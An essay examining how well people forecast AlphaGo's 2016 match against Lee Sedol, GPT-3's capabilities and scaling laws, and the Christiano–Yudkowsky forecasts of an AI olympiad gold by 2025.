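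Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had solved draughts, favoured Lee Sedol over AlphaGo, telling Scientific American "I would put my money on the human". He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that lacked experience, and noted that Deep Blue took eight years to get from regularly beating grandmasters to beating Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might need only another year or two.

The forum poll is the largest record of what Go players thought. It now has 113 votes, with 80 (71%) for Lee, 23 (20%) for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". Both percentages may include late votes, because Uberdude had not set the poll to close when the match began. After the first game, Uberdude counted 17 votes for AlphaGo by any margin, six fewer than now. After the last game, Uberdude congratulated the seven people who had predicted 4–1 to AlphaGo, but that option now has 12 votes. At least one person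 seems to have chosen the correct score more than a year late, since a copy of the results in pookpooi's thread *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017) gives it 10% rather than today's 11%. Without the late votes that can be identified, AlphaGo had about 16% on the eve of the match.

The poll also doesn't show how likely voters thought an AlphaGo win was. One member, CutFirstThinkLater, sided with Lee but thought the two had "basically similar chances". A voter with that view would add a full vote to Lee's total while giving AlphaGo a nearly 50% chance. In 2017, another member remembered voting "too close to call" because there was no option for having too little information.

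CutFirstThinkLater also argued that the score would probably be lopsided. The best human players are close in strength because they are all near the limit of human ability, and a slightly stronger player wins most games of Go. A program doesn't share that limit, so it would probably be clearly weaker or clearly stronger than Lee. CutFirstThinkLater therefore thought a 4–1 win for Lee was most likely and a 5–0 win for AlphaGo second most likely, but preferred to bet on AlphaGo because most Go players were underrating it.

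Uberdude offered to bet other forum members £10 at even odds that Lee would win. On the bitcoin site BitBet, someone staked 10 bitcoins, then worth about $4,000, on AlphaGo, and shortly before the match the site was offering roughly even odds. Those odds aren't a reliable guide to what bettors believed, because forum members had read that BitBet was suspending payouts, and a bettor who doubts that a site will pay may ignore good odds.

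### What the forecasting sites expected

Good Judgment Open opened its question on 2 February. The question attracted 571 forecasters, who made 1,224 forecasts. The site's older questions had averaged 160 forecasters. On 8 March the crowd gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and its forecast had been fairly stable since early February. The Metaculus crowd gave 64% and had been similarly stable. Good Judgment Open's closing forecast of 98% came after two games.

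Some participants disagreed strongly with the crowd. One of them, whom another participant addressed as a superforecaster, went from 10% down to 5%. This forecaster was working on about 50 questions at the time and ranked the AlphaGo forecast among the five they were most confident about. They set out their reasons on Good Judgment Open:

- Lee was in a different league from Fan Hui, who "would be very lucky to win 1 in 10 even games" against him. Yet Fan Hui had won two of the informal games against AlphaGo and, the forecaster thought, had underperformed.
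- The professional Myungwan Kim had reviewed the October games and found that AlphaGo timed some moves badly and misjudged how the value of stones changed. Kim also thought that a program playing mostly against itself would stop improving.
- Chess programs had taken nine years to get from beating an International Master, a rank below grandmaster, to beating Kasparov. Doing the same in Go in five months would be "really ambitious".

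The first argument doesn't support a figure as low as 5% without further assumptions. If Fan Hui would win one game in ten against Lee and won two in ten against AlphaGo, then AlphaGo should win about 31% of its games against Lee, and 17% of five-game matches. For its chance of winning the match to fall to 4%, Fan Hui's chance of winning a game against Lee would have to be one in twenty. The forecaster may well have meant something like that by "very lucky", but both match estimates are for AlphaGo as it played in October. The 5% forecast therefore left little room for later improvement, although the forecaster said it included some and would otherwise have been closer to 1%.

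The chess comparison was also weak because it came from a single game with a different kind of program. AlphaGo had apparently risen from amateur to professional strength within a year.

Another participant, WJK, asked the forecaster why DeepMind would play in March and offer a million dollars if it thought it had a 5% chance, instead of waiting until April or May. WJK argued that even someone who would have said 5% in October should have gone well above that once DeepMind announced the match. The forecaster replied, "I don't want to read too much into the DeepMind team's actions." They admitted that they might be making a serious mistake, and advised WJK not to be swayed by their forecast because their recent scores had been awful.

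WJK put similar questions to a second participant, also addressed as a superforecaster, who had given AlphaGo an 8% chance. This forecaster had spent 45 to 75 minutes on the question and knew that the consensus favoured AlphaGo. They replied on Good Judgment Open with examples of questions the consensus had got wrong, such as the Iowa Republican caucuses, where it had favoured Donald Trump over Ted Cruz. They agreed that a bet on Lee at 3 to 2 would be a "no-brainer" but didn't want to make one.

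They also described the site as a kind of game and said that "part of my forecast of 8%" came from playing it. Good Judgment Open ranks participants by their Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Honest forecasts get the best scores on average, but a more extreme forecast can improve the chance of ranking near the top. The 8% is therefore less useful as a record of belief, and this forecaster may have thought AlphaGo's chances were somewhat better.

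### Four games to one

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, said, "It's happened once, it's probably going to happen again now." The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* records that after losing the second game, Lee said he was "quite speechless" and had never felt ahead. On 12 March he lost the third game and with it the match.

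AlphaGo's win carried about 0.6 bits of surprise for someone who had given it a 65% chance, compared with 1 bit at Hajin Lee's even odds, 3.6 for the 8% forecast and 4.3 for the 5% forecast. This is evidence in favour of the crowds, but one match can't show that forecasting sites are generally better judges than players. The players may have judged the October version correctly and misjudged its progress over the next five months. Uberdude, who had expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, concluded after the match that AlphaGo had "improved a lot". If the final score of 4–1 reflected their true strengths, AlphaGo was about 240 rating points above Lee and had gained roughly 470 since October, though five games are far too few to measure this well.

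After two games, opinion had moved too far towards AlphaGo. On Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 forecasters gave Lee a 25% chance, with a range of 10% to 59%. If his chance was the same in every game, that means about 9% per game. The two results alone could not justify a figure as low as 25%. Someone who began by treating every possible winning rate for AlphaGo as equally likely, and then saw it win twice, would give Lee a 50% chance of winning at least one of the next three. Forecasters also knew about the 5–0 score against Fan Hui and had heard commentators praise AlphaGo's play, which could explain the lower figure.

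After the third game, a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute suggested that, for all anyone could tell, AlphaGo might win even if Lee received a one-stone handicap. Lee won the fourth game the next day. Commentators called his 78th move brilliant, and AlphaGo followed it with a mistake, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). Lee's win was 2 bits of surprise for the Metaculus crowd, more than three times as much as AlphaGo's win in the match. Lee resigned the fifth game after 280 moves.

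A year later, hardly anyone expected a human to beat AlphaGo. In January 2017 Metaculus opened the question *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?*, and 181 forecasters put the chance at 1%. No human did. That spring, 46 of 53 voters on Life in 19x19 expected AlphaGo to beat both Ke Jie, then the world's top-rated player, and a team of Chinese professionals.

### The 20% that Yudkowsky remembered

Five years after the match, accounts of the odds differed. In February 2021 Astral Codex Ten said that, once AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, people thought it "moderately likely" to beat Lee too, which fits the 64% and 65% on the forecasting sites. Later that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning and that he had not disagreed.

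Yudkowsky said this in a discussion about how suddenly AI progress arrives, which he, Cotra and Paul Christiano published as a transcript. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected fairly smooth progress, told Yudkowsky he was "overestimating how big a jump alphago is". Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo an example of good forecasters failing to see a jump coming. He said he had bet with the superforecasters and changed his mind afterwards.

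A reader looked up the two forecasting sites and posted their figures, 65% and 64%. The reader argued that if these represented the superforecasters, the example was evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because they had been right and he had been wrong. By this reasoning, people should trust the superforecasters a little more and Yudkowsky a little less.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone could take part on either site, and that he had meant superforecasters specifically, whom he recalled being at around 20%. He linked to a superforecaster's comment on Good Judgment Open, but warned that his memory of reading it at the time might be false. He said he would be surprised to have misremembered this so badly, because he had bet his own money and advised others to bet too.

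Neither site's crowd gave AlphaGo a 20% chance in the weeks before the match. After checking the distribution of forecasts on Metaculus, the reader added that quite a few individuals did choose 20%, but more than 80% of participants went higher.

The forecasts of 5% and 8% show that at least two reputed superforecasters were very sceptical, so Yudkowsky's memory has some basis. But WJK had questioned those two because their forecasts were so low, so they don't show what superforecasters predicted on average. The crowd's 65% doesn't show that either. If superforecasters made up a tenth of the participants and averaged 20%, and the crowd forecast were a simple average, everyone else would only have needed to average 70% to bring it to 65%. To find out, someone would have to separate the superforecasters' forecasts from the rest and take their average in early March.

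Without the odds, Yudkowsky's bet doesn't show how likely he thought AlphaGo was to win. Someone who bet on Lee at even money could have put AlphaGo's chance at 20% or 45%, since any figure below 50% would have justified the bet.

Another reader wondered whether the 20% Yudkowsky remembered came from the earlier Metaculus question about beating a professional in 2016. By one reading, that question was at about 20% before the Fan Hui news, but Yudkowsky dated his memory to February 2016, after that news.

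Someone else in the discussion thought the mix-up hardly mattered, because that question's jump from 20% to 90% still showed that AlphaGo had caught forecasters unprepared. That is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's broader point, but it changes the example to forecasters' surprise at the January announcement, on a question that covered only a single year.

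## GPT-3: what was foreseen, how it was received and how it was retold

People could put a probability on the outcome of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in advance, because it had a date and two possible winners. Forecasters had no such clearly defined event to predict for GPT-3. OpenAI posted a paper about it on 28 May 2020, and readers disagreed about whether it was an advance and, if so, what kind.

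GPT-3 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each, mostly from web pages. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The smallest of the eight had 125 million parameters, and the largest, GPT-3 itself, had 175 billion. OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, had almost the same design, with 1.5 billion parameters.

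In 2020 researchers normally adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of solved examples. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 solved examples in GPT-3's prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, then added an unsolved one for the model to complete. They called this few-shot learning, and it did not change the model's parameters. A one-shot prompt had a single solved example, and a zero-shot prompt had only an instruction.

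The results were uneven. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. All three scores beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. On another set, Natural Questions, GPT-3 got 29.9%, while a fine-tuned model with a sixteenth of the parameters got 36.6%.

### What there was to predict

Someone who was right about GPT-3's size and wrong about everything else could still truthfully claim to have expected it, because the claim could refer to any of several predictions. Before May 2020, a forecaster could have said that someone would soon train a model this large, or that its average error would keep falling on trend. Bolder predictions would have been that a few examples in a prompt would rival fine-tuning, that a text predictor would learn to add three-digit numbers, or that the public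 would want to use one.

Of the predictions about GPT-3, those about its size are the easiest to check. Brown and colleagues list earlier large models with 100 million, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion parameters. The last was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, from February 2020. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) estimated that the largest models were growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around February 2021, about eight months after GPT-3 did. That estimate was made after GPT-3's release, so people in early 2020 may have measured a different pace. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) was one of the fullest early responses to GPT-3, had expected closer to 100 billion parameters.

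Forecasts of what GPT-3 would be able to do are much harder to find. In a note dated December 2020, Gwern wrote that no one was on record as successfully predicting the specific capabilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Gwern may have missed a forecast, but without a dated probability for a defined event, we can't calculate bits of surprise for GPT-3 as we could for AlphaGo.

### The scaling laws of January 2020

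*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published four months before GPT-3, was the best public basis for a forecast. The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted text outside its training data. All ten also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so this was a forecast by insiders, but they had published it for anyone to use.

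Kaplan and colleagues measure loss, which is a model's average surprise at the token that came next. It is like a forecaster's surprise in bits, but they use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A loss of 2.3 nats means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

For models with enough data and training, they found that the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in this way:

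L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a fixed number multiplies the loss by a fixed number, whatever the starting size. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Increasing them tenfold multiplies it by about 0.84, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes it easy to extend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope can differ between experiments, and treats the law as a local summary of measurements rather than a universal theorem.

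Similar laws held for training data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. The computation law suits GPT-3 best, because OpenAI followed the paper's advice to train a very large model on relatively little text and stop early. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations). For that much computation, the January 2020 law gives a loss of 1.76 nats. Gwern calculated that the curve Brown and colleagues fitted to their own models gives 1.73.

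Such close agreement may be partly luck, since the two groups of models were trained on different mixtures of text. But Brown and colleagues extended the earlier trend by two more orders of magnitude of computation and found at most a slight departure from it. So the fall in average loss is the part of GPT-3's results that had been clearly predicted in print, with numbers.

The prediction was also riskier than the straight line suggests. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their laws had to contradict each other eventually. By their figures, ten times the computation should be used to train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. Eventually, the loss predicted by the computation law would be lower than so little data could support. They put that point near 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of about ten, and expected the laws to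 fail there or earlier. GPT-3 used about a third of that computation.

The scaling laws did not predict what a model with a given loss could do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether a lower loss made models better at relevant tasks. They also warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They anticipated the later argument about such changes but did not predict any particular one.

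### Other statements for and against scale

Earlier enthusiasm for larger models was less specific. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying in the summer of 2019: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." The prediction turned out well, but almost any success would have confirmed it. Gwern also credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1998 that AI research was held up by the lack of cheap computing. Moravec expected affordable machines to reach the level of lizards and mice in the 2010s and to rival humans in the 2020s. His forecasts had dates, but they were about computing power and did not cover models that learn a task from examples in a prompt.

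One objection to scaling was specific enough to test. In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that text alone was not enough for successful communication, which depends on shared experience of the physical and social world. Brown and colleagues report that Bisk and colleagues also considered LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of the largest models had just raised the best score by only 1.5 points, and Bisk and colleagues concluded that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward".

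GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG, which held the record of 68.0%. That is 3.3 doublings, so at the slow trend of 1.5 points per doubling, a reader of Bisk and colleagues would have expected about 73%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, somewhat above the trend, and 86.4% with them, far above it.

The larger gain depended on how the task was presented as well as on the model's size. Nothing in an ordinary language model's input indicates that a LAMBADA answer must be exactly one word, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format made the requirement clear. With those examples, even Brown and colleagues' model with 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion. Bisk and colleagues were too pessimistic about the benchmark, partly because they extrapolated from scores obtained with a poorer way of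 asking the question. GPT-3's score doesn't refute their broader claim about shared experience, which doesn't depend on LAMBADA.

### A disappointing paper

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or a press campaign, and according to Gwern, researchers showed remarkably little interest. Within days, nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who worked with language models and ran a bot based on GPT-2, published a detailed response titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*.

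Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had shown how much a language model gains from size when people didn't yet know this. By the time GPT-3 appeared, Nostalgebraist wrote, everyone knew, and several groups had been making larger models for a year. The GPT-3 paper mostly reported scores on standard benchmarks, and GPT-3 fell short of the best fine-tuned models on many of them. One graph showed that adding examples after the first hardly helped.

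The blogger nostalgebraist was more impressed by results that the paper treated as minor. Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence that used it. By nostalgebraist's count, it succeeded in all six attempts. Developmental linguists give children tasks like this, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, had focused on similar ones in a critique of GPT-2. GPT-3 thus did well at something a sceptic had identified as a weakness of language models. Six attempts are very few, though, and nostalgebraist was puzzled that OpenAI had not run more.

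The post also questioned whether GPT-3 learned anything from the examples in its prompts. For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues gave it 50 solved sums, but someone who can already add wouldn't need that many. Nostalgebraist guessed that the researchers pictured a model that had learned arithmetic during training and needed the examples only to identify the task. The paper's finding that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic with no examples than any of the smaller models did with them is consistent with that explanation.

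The scrambled-word puzzles are better evidence of learning from a prompt, because they are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 to recover it. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Even so, a model might already have the skill and need the examples only to understand the request.

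Nostalgebraist returned to this problem in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). A few-shot score combines two abilities, working out what the prompt asks for and doing it, and larger models improve at both. On most of the tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller, so models could already do those tasks before GPT-3. GPT-3 needed much less preparation to do them, which could be a great advance or a minor convenience, depending on what one wanted from a language model.

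### The charge of hindsight bias

Readers of the 2020 post argued about hindsight bias, which is why records of predictions are necessary. A commenter called dxu asked nostalgebraist what past experience would have predicted, in advance, about a model with 175 billion parameters. If it would have predicted nothing clear, dxu wrote, the verdict on the paper was just "hindsight bias".

Nostalgebraist answered that existing trends pointed to better text prediction and better scores on other tasks, with or without fine-tuning, though fine-tuned models would still have a large lead. Nostalgebraist cited published work, including the GPT-2 paper's graph of zero-shot scores against model size. Dxu thought this amounted to predicting that trends would continue to some unknown degree, since nobody could have drawn the curves for particular benchmarks beforehand.

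Both nostalgebraist and dxu had a point. The published trends favoured nostalgebraist's general expectation, and anyone could have looked them up in April. But nostalgebraist stated it after reading the results, and Fischhoff's students overestimated what they would have said when they, too, already knew the outcome. The expectation also included no numbers that GPT-3's results could have contradicted. The same criticism applies to those who found GPT-3 a revelation, because dxu did not produce an earlier forecast either.

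One reader in the thread did give numbers. They had seen some of the earlier papers and were "somewhat confident" that larger models would keep improving, but "didn't quite believe it, deep down". GPT-3 raised their probability that language models could be scaled up, from perhaps 60% to 90%. If GPT-3 had settled the question, a prior probability of 60% would mean 0.7 bits of surprise. But the reader gave the 60% figure only after the paper appeared, and their remaining 10% doubt shows that no agreed event had settled the question.

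In the same thread, dxu and nostalgebraist disagreed about whether the published graphs showed any sudden change. On eight tasks, dxu saw flat or erratic results for small models followed by a jump or a much steeper rise, and compared this to a phase change in physics. Nostalgebraist found the comparison persuasive at first, then looked at the graphs again and decided that most of the jumps were noise.

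### What people saw when they could use it

In the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other programs send text to the model and receive its continuation. Users could then try tasks that were not in the paper. Gwern used it to write poetry and jokes, and also describes a mostly working JavaScript tutorial. Other users showed it operating web browsers through code. Gwern thinks none of the standard benchmark scores would have led a reader to expect such varied and creative output.

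Nostalgebraist had found the paper unsurprising and had expected GPT-3's scores, but not how people would use the model. In a later comment on the 2020 post, the blogger said that the API's release "blindsided me". Nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work, because preparing a few days' worth of training examples gave better results. But OpenAI wanted people to use language models entirely through written prompts.

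Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* discusses the idea that simple neural networks will become intelligent if they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. Gwern admits to having been surprised. Despite the published scaling laws, Gwern had thought that the gains from size were starting to taper off in recent large models, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. The gains did not taper off, and Gwern concluded that models 100 to 1,000 times larger were worth building.

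Gwern's essay overstates the improvement in loss. It says that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits (base-2 logarithms) and the second appears to be in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, which is also what Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for a model of its size, so the drop was about 25%. Nostalgebraist quoted the 50% figure in 2021 without correcting it. The smaller drop makes the new abilities harder to foresee from the loss curve, since a forecaster would have had to predict them from half the improvement.

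### Average loss and three-digit sums

Much of the dispute over whether people had predicted GPT-3 comes from treating loss and abilities as one thing. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model's average loss falls predictably as it grows, but a particular ability can appear abruptly. The paper's main example is three-digit addition. OpenAI's models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and GPT-3 got 80%.

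This is possible because any one task makes up a tiny part of the text used to measure the loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which varies more from day to day than the seasonal average does. In Gwern's example from grammar, a model that guesses at random whether to call a woman "he" or "she" makes an error that every reader notices, yet always getting the pronoun right would lower its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. An important skill can therefore make no visible difference to the curve.

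Other models showed similar jumps. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects on which guessing gives 25%. The full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. A Google model that wrote programs made very small gains as it grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters. When Google doubled its size to 138 billion, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%.

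On TriviaQA, by contrast, scores rose smoothly with model size. Brown and colleagues also asked people to tell short news articles written by their models from real ones. People were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, about 60% for the mid-sized ones and 52% for GPT-3, barely better than guessing. Someone with only the smaller models' results could have extended that trend fairly well. On the sums, they would have seen scores near zero and then 8%, which is compatible with nearly any score for a model thirteen times larger.

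Outsiders could not try to predict GPT-3's arithmetic scores from those of smaller models, because Brown and colleagues published both in the same paper. Until then, the public had a scaling law for the loss but no series of arithmetic scores to extend.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. A debate followed over whether such abilities exist or only appear to because of how researchers score the models.

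### Did the scoring create the jump?

Rylan Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps are a "mirage" produced by the choice of measure, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. Addition shows how this could work. OpenAI counted a sum as right only if every digit was right. If an answer has three digits and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability q³. The third column here shows q, calculated from the published scores, and the fourth comes from the size law of Kaplan and colleagues.

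| Parameters | Sums right | Digits right, if independent | Loss from the size law (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% | Under 22% | Above 2.07 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% | 1.95 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% | 1.60 |

Between the last two models, correct sums increase tenfold, but correct digits only roughly double by this calculation, while the loss falls by 18%. The calculation is only an illustration, because many of the sums have four digits, carrying makes the digits depend on one another, and GPT-3 does not write numbers one digit at a time. But it shows that a skill can improve steadily for a long time before it produces many fully correct answers.

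Later work disputes how much this explanation covers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that several jumps remain when performance is measured differently, including those in modular arithmetic and in transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. It also reports Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that most measures used in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, show no emergence, but it questions their criterion for counting a jump.

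*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a measure may change smoothly because it misses the ability in question. The Brier score, for example, is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread, a model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The paper compares models by their loss and finds that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous measures.

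A further objection, which concerns GPT-3 more directly, comes from Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* They attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. That may explain why a model can do a given task, but it doesn't explain learning from the prompt, the ability that surprised many people in 2020.

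These arguments would have been of little practical help to a forecaster before May 2020. Counting correct digits might have helped, but only someone with access to the smaller models could have done it. A loss threshold would have helped only after researchers had found it for each ability. Whole-answer accuracy, the measure that rose abruptly, was also the one that mattered for usefulness, because a user who wants a correct sum has no use for one that is 93% correct per digit.

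### Who had predicted it all along?

Two years after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern accused researchers of rewriting their expectations. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) says that GPT-3 was scoffed at first and that the consensus was "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Within half a year, it says, the GPT-3 paper had won a prize and researchers were rushing to explain how they "had predicted it all along". Gwern names none of them, so readers cannot compare their later claims with what they had written before.

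The description of the first reaction is too strong for at least one audience, the readers of the forum LessWrong. Gwern's example is nostalgebraist's post there, but the most highly rated comment disagreed with the post and said that GPT-3 had confirmed a prediction from the GPT-2 paper. Another reader noted a large number of votes against the post. Academic researchers may have been more dismissive.

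Nostalgebraist also comes closest, of anyone in these sources, to fitting the charge, having called better results on other tasks "utterly unsurprising" within days of the paper. But in the later comment, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism while admitting to having treated it as settled that larger models were fundamentally like smaller ones. Nostalgebraist wrote that there had clearly been no such consensus and that people still disagreed about it.

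The OpenAI researchers had the strongest claim to have foreseen GPT-3, but some of them later stressed what they could not foresee. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the scaling-law paper of January 2020, which warned of hidden changes in capability. By February 2022 all five had moved to Anthropic and co-written a paper with Ganguli and others, which says that specific abilities can't be predicted. The two statements are consistent, and neither paper claims to have predicted GPT-3's arithmetic.

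Two other accounts, both from 2021, also emphasise surprise. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that such capabilities came merely from a larger model and more data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a yearly survey of the field, calls GPT-3's ability to do tasks from few or no examples "surprising behavior" that was mostly absent in GPT-2. It also says that OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in July 2020, which was two months after the paper came out. A reader who relied on that date could mistake an opinion formed in June, when the paper was already available, for a forecast.

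The actions of other laboratories also suggest that not everyone had foreseen GPT-3. Gwern estimates that training it cost about $5 million, which Google or DeepMind could easily have afforded. Yet five months after the paper, by Gwern's count, nobody had released a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG. Other laboratories may not have expected GPT-3's results, or they may have expected them but, like nostalgebraist, doubted that they were worth the money. Five months is also a short time to plan and train such a model.

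Gwern's account has the same weakness as the ones it criticises. The essay says that "all of this" was "easily predicted" if one had listened to the right people, and names Moravec, Sutskever, Amodei and a few others. Yet it also says that no one is on record as predicting GPT-3's specific capabilities, and that Gwern had expected the gains from scaling to diminish. The two claims are consistent only if "all of this" means that larger networks would keep improving. Even then, a reader in 2019 would have needed to know whom to listen to, and Gwern had read the scaling papers and still doubted them.

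## The Christiano and Yudkowsky forecasts of an olympiad gold by 2025

Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win an olympiad gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They made these forecasts more than three years before it happened, as a small test of their opposing views about how AI advances. No money was at stake. Nobody seems to have put a probability on GPT-3's abilities beforehand.

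### Looking for something to disagree about

Christiano expected AI to improve in small steps, so any system powerful enough to endanger the world would follow earlier ones that did almost the same thing slightly less well. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system could be an odd prototype from a poorly funded part of the field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane had been. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who expected a revolution as gradual as the agricultural or industrial ones.

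The two views were hard to tell apart in the short run. In the September 2021 discussion where Yudkowsky recalled the Go odds, he and Christiano considered betting on Nvidia's share price, the income from OpenAI's programming tool Codex and economic growth. None of these gave them a clean bet. Yudkowsky later said that both would forecast the next few years by extending straight trend lines where these existed. He also thought that some of the events that would prove him right would come too close to the end of the world to settle a bet.

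Christiano kept pressing Yudkowsky for forecasts made in advance because each man thought past events supported his view, as in their dispute over AlphaGo. He wanted them partly to "correct for my hindsight bias". Yudkowsky demanded the same of him, replying that it was not enough to be unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found their disagreement in November 2021, in the comments under the published discussion. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs lacked one key trick, as Go programs had before AlphaGo. He wrote that he would "not be surprised at all" if theorem proving made shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI met the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. The Grand Challenge was a public call for an AI that could win an olympiad gold.

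### How 1% became 8%

Christiano first responded that the challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". He gave about a 1% chance of success in 2024, raised that to perhaps 2% after a little more thought, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. He had been to the olympiad in 2008 and was working from memory.

Christiano then checked past papers. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, and he had assumed that a gold usually took five full solutions, but four had been enough more often than he remembered. He considered how a very impressive theorem prover would have done in each contest from 2011 to 2020. He thought a gold was unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in 2011 and 2015. An AI would also get several attempts, and one easy paper might be enough. He settled on 8% for a gold and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem.

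A reader mentioned to Yudkowsky that Metaculus forecasters gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16%, which he later described as doubling the Metaculus forecast. He said he would need to look into it before saying how much higher he would go.

Part of that doubling may be because Yudkowsky was forecasting an easier event. The Grand Challenge required the AI's makers to release it as open source before the contest, and he excluded this condition from his forecast. Another reader guessed that most Metaculus forecasters had overlooked the condition, in which case the two numbers are comparable.

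### The terms of February 2022

Early in 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two from the olympiad. Readers of *OpenAI Solves Some Formal Math Olympiad Problems* discussed how much it meant, and one did not consider it a huge breakthrough. It did prompt Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, to publish the forecasts in full:

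- **Gold:** an AI built before the contest wins a gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 olympiad, within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.
- **Hardest problem:** an AI solves the hardest problem at one of those olympiads under the same conditions. Christiano gave this less than 4%, and Yudkowsky named no figure.
- **Bronze or silver:** Christiano guessed 20%, said he had hardly thought about it, and would neither change his views nor give Yudkowsky credit if it happened.

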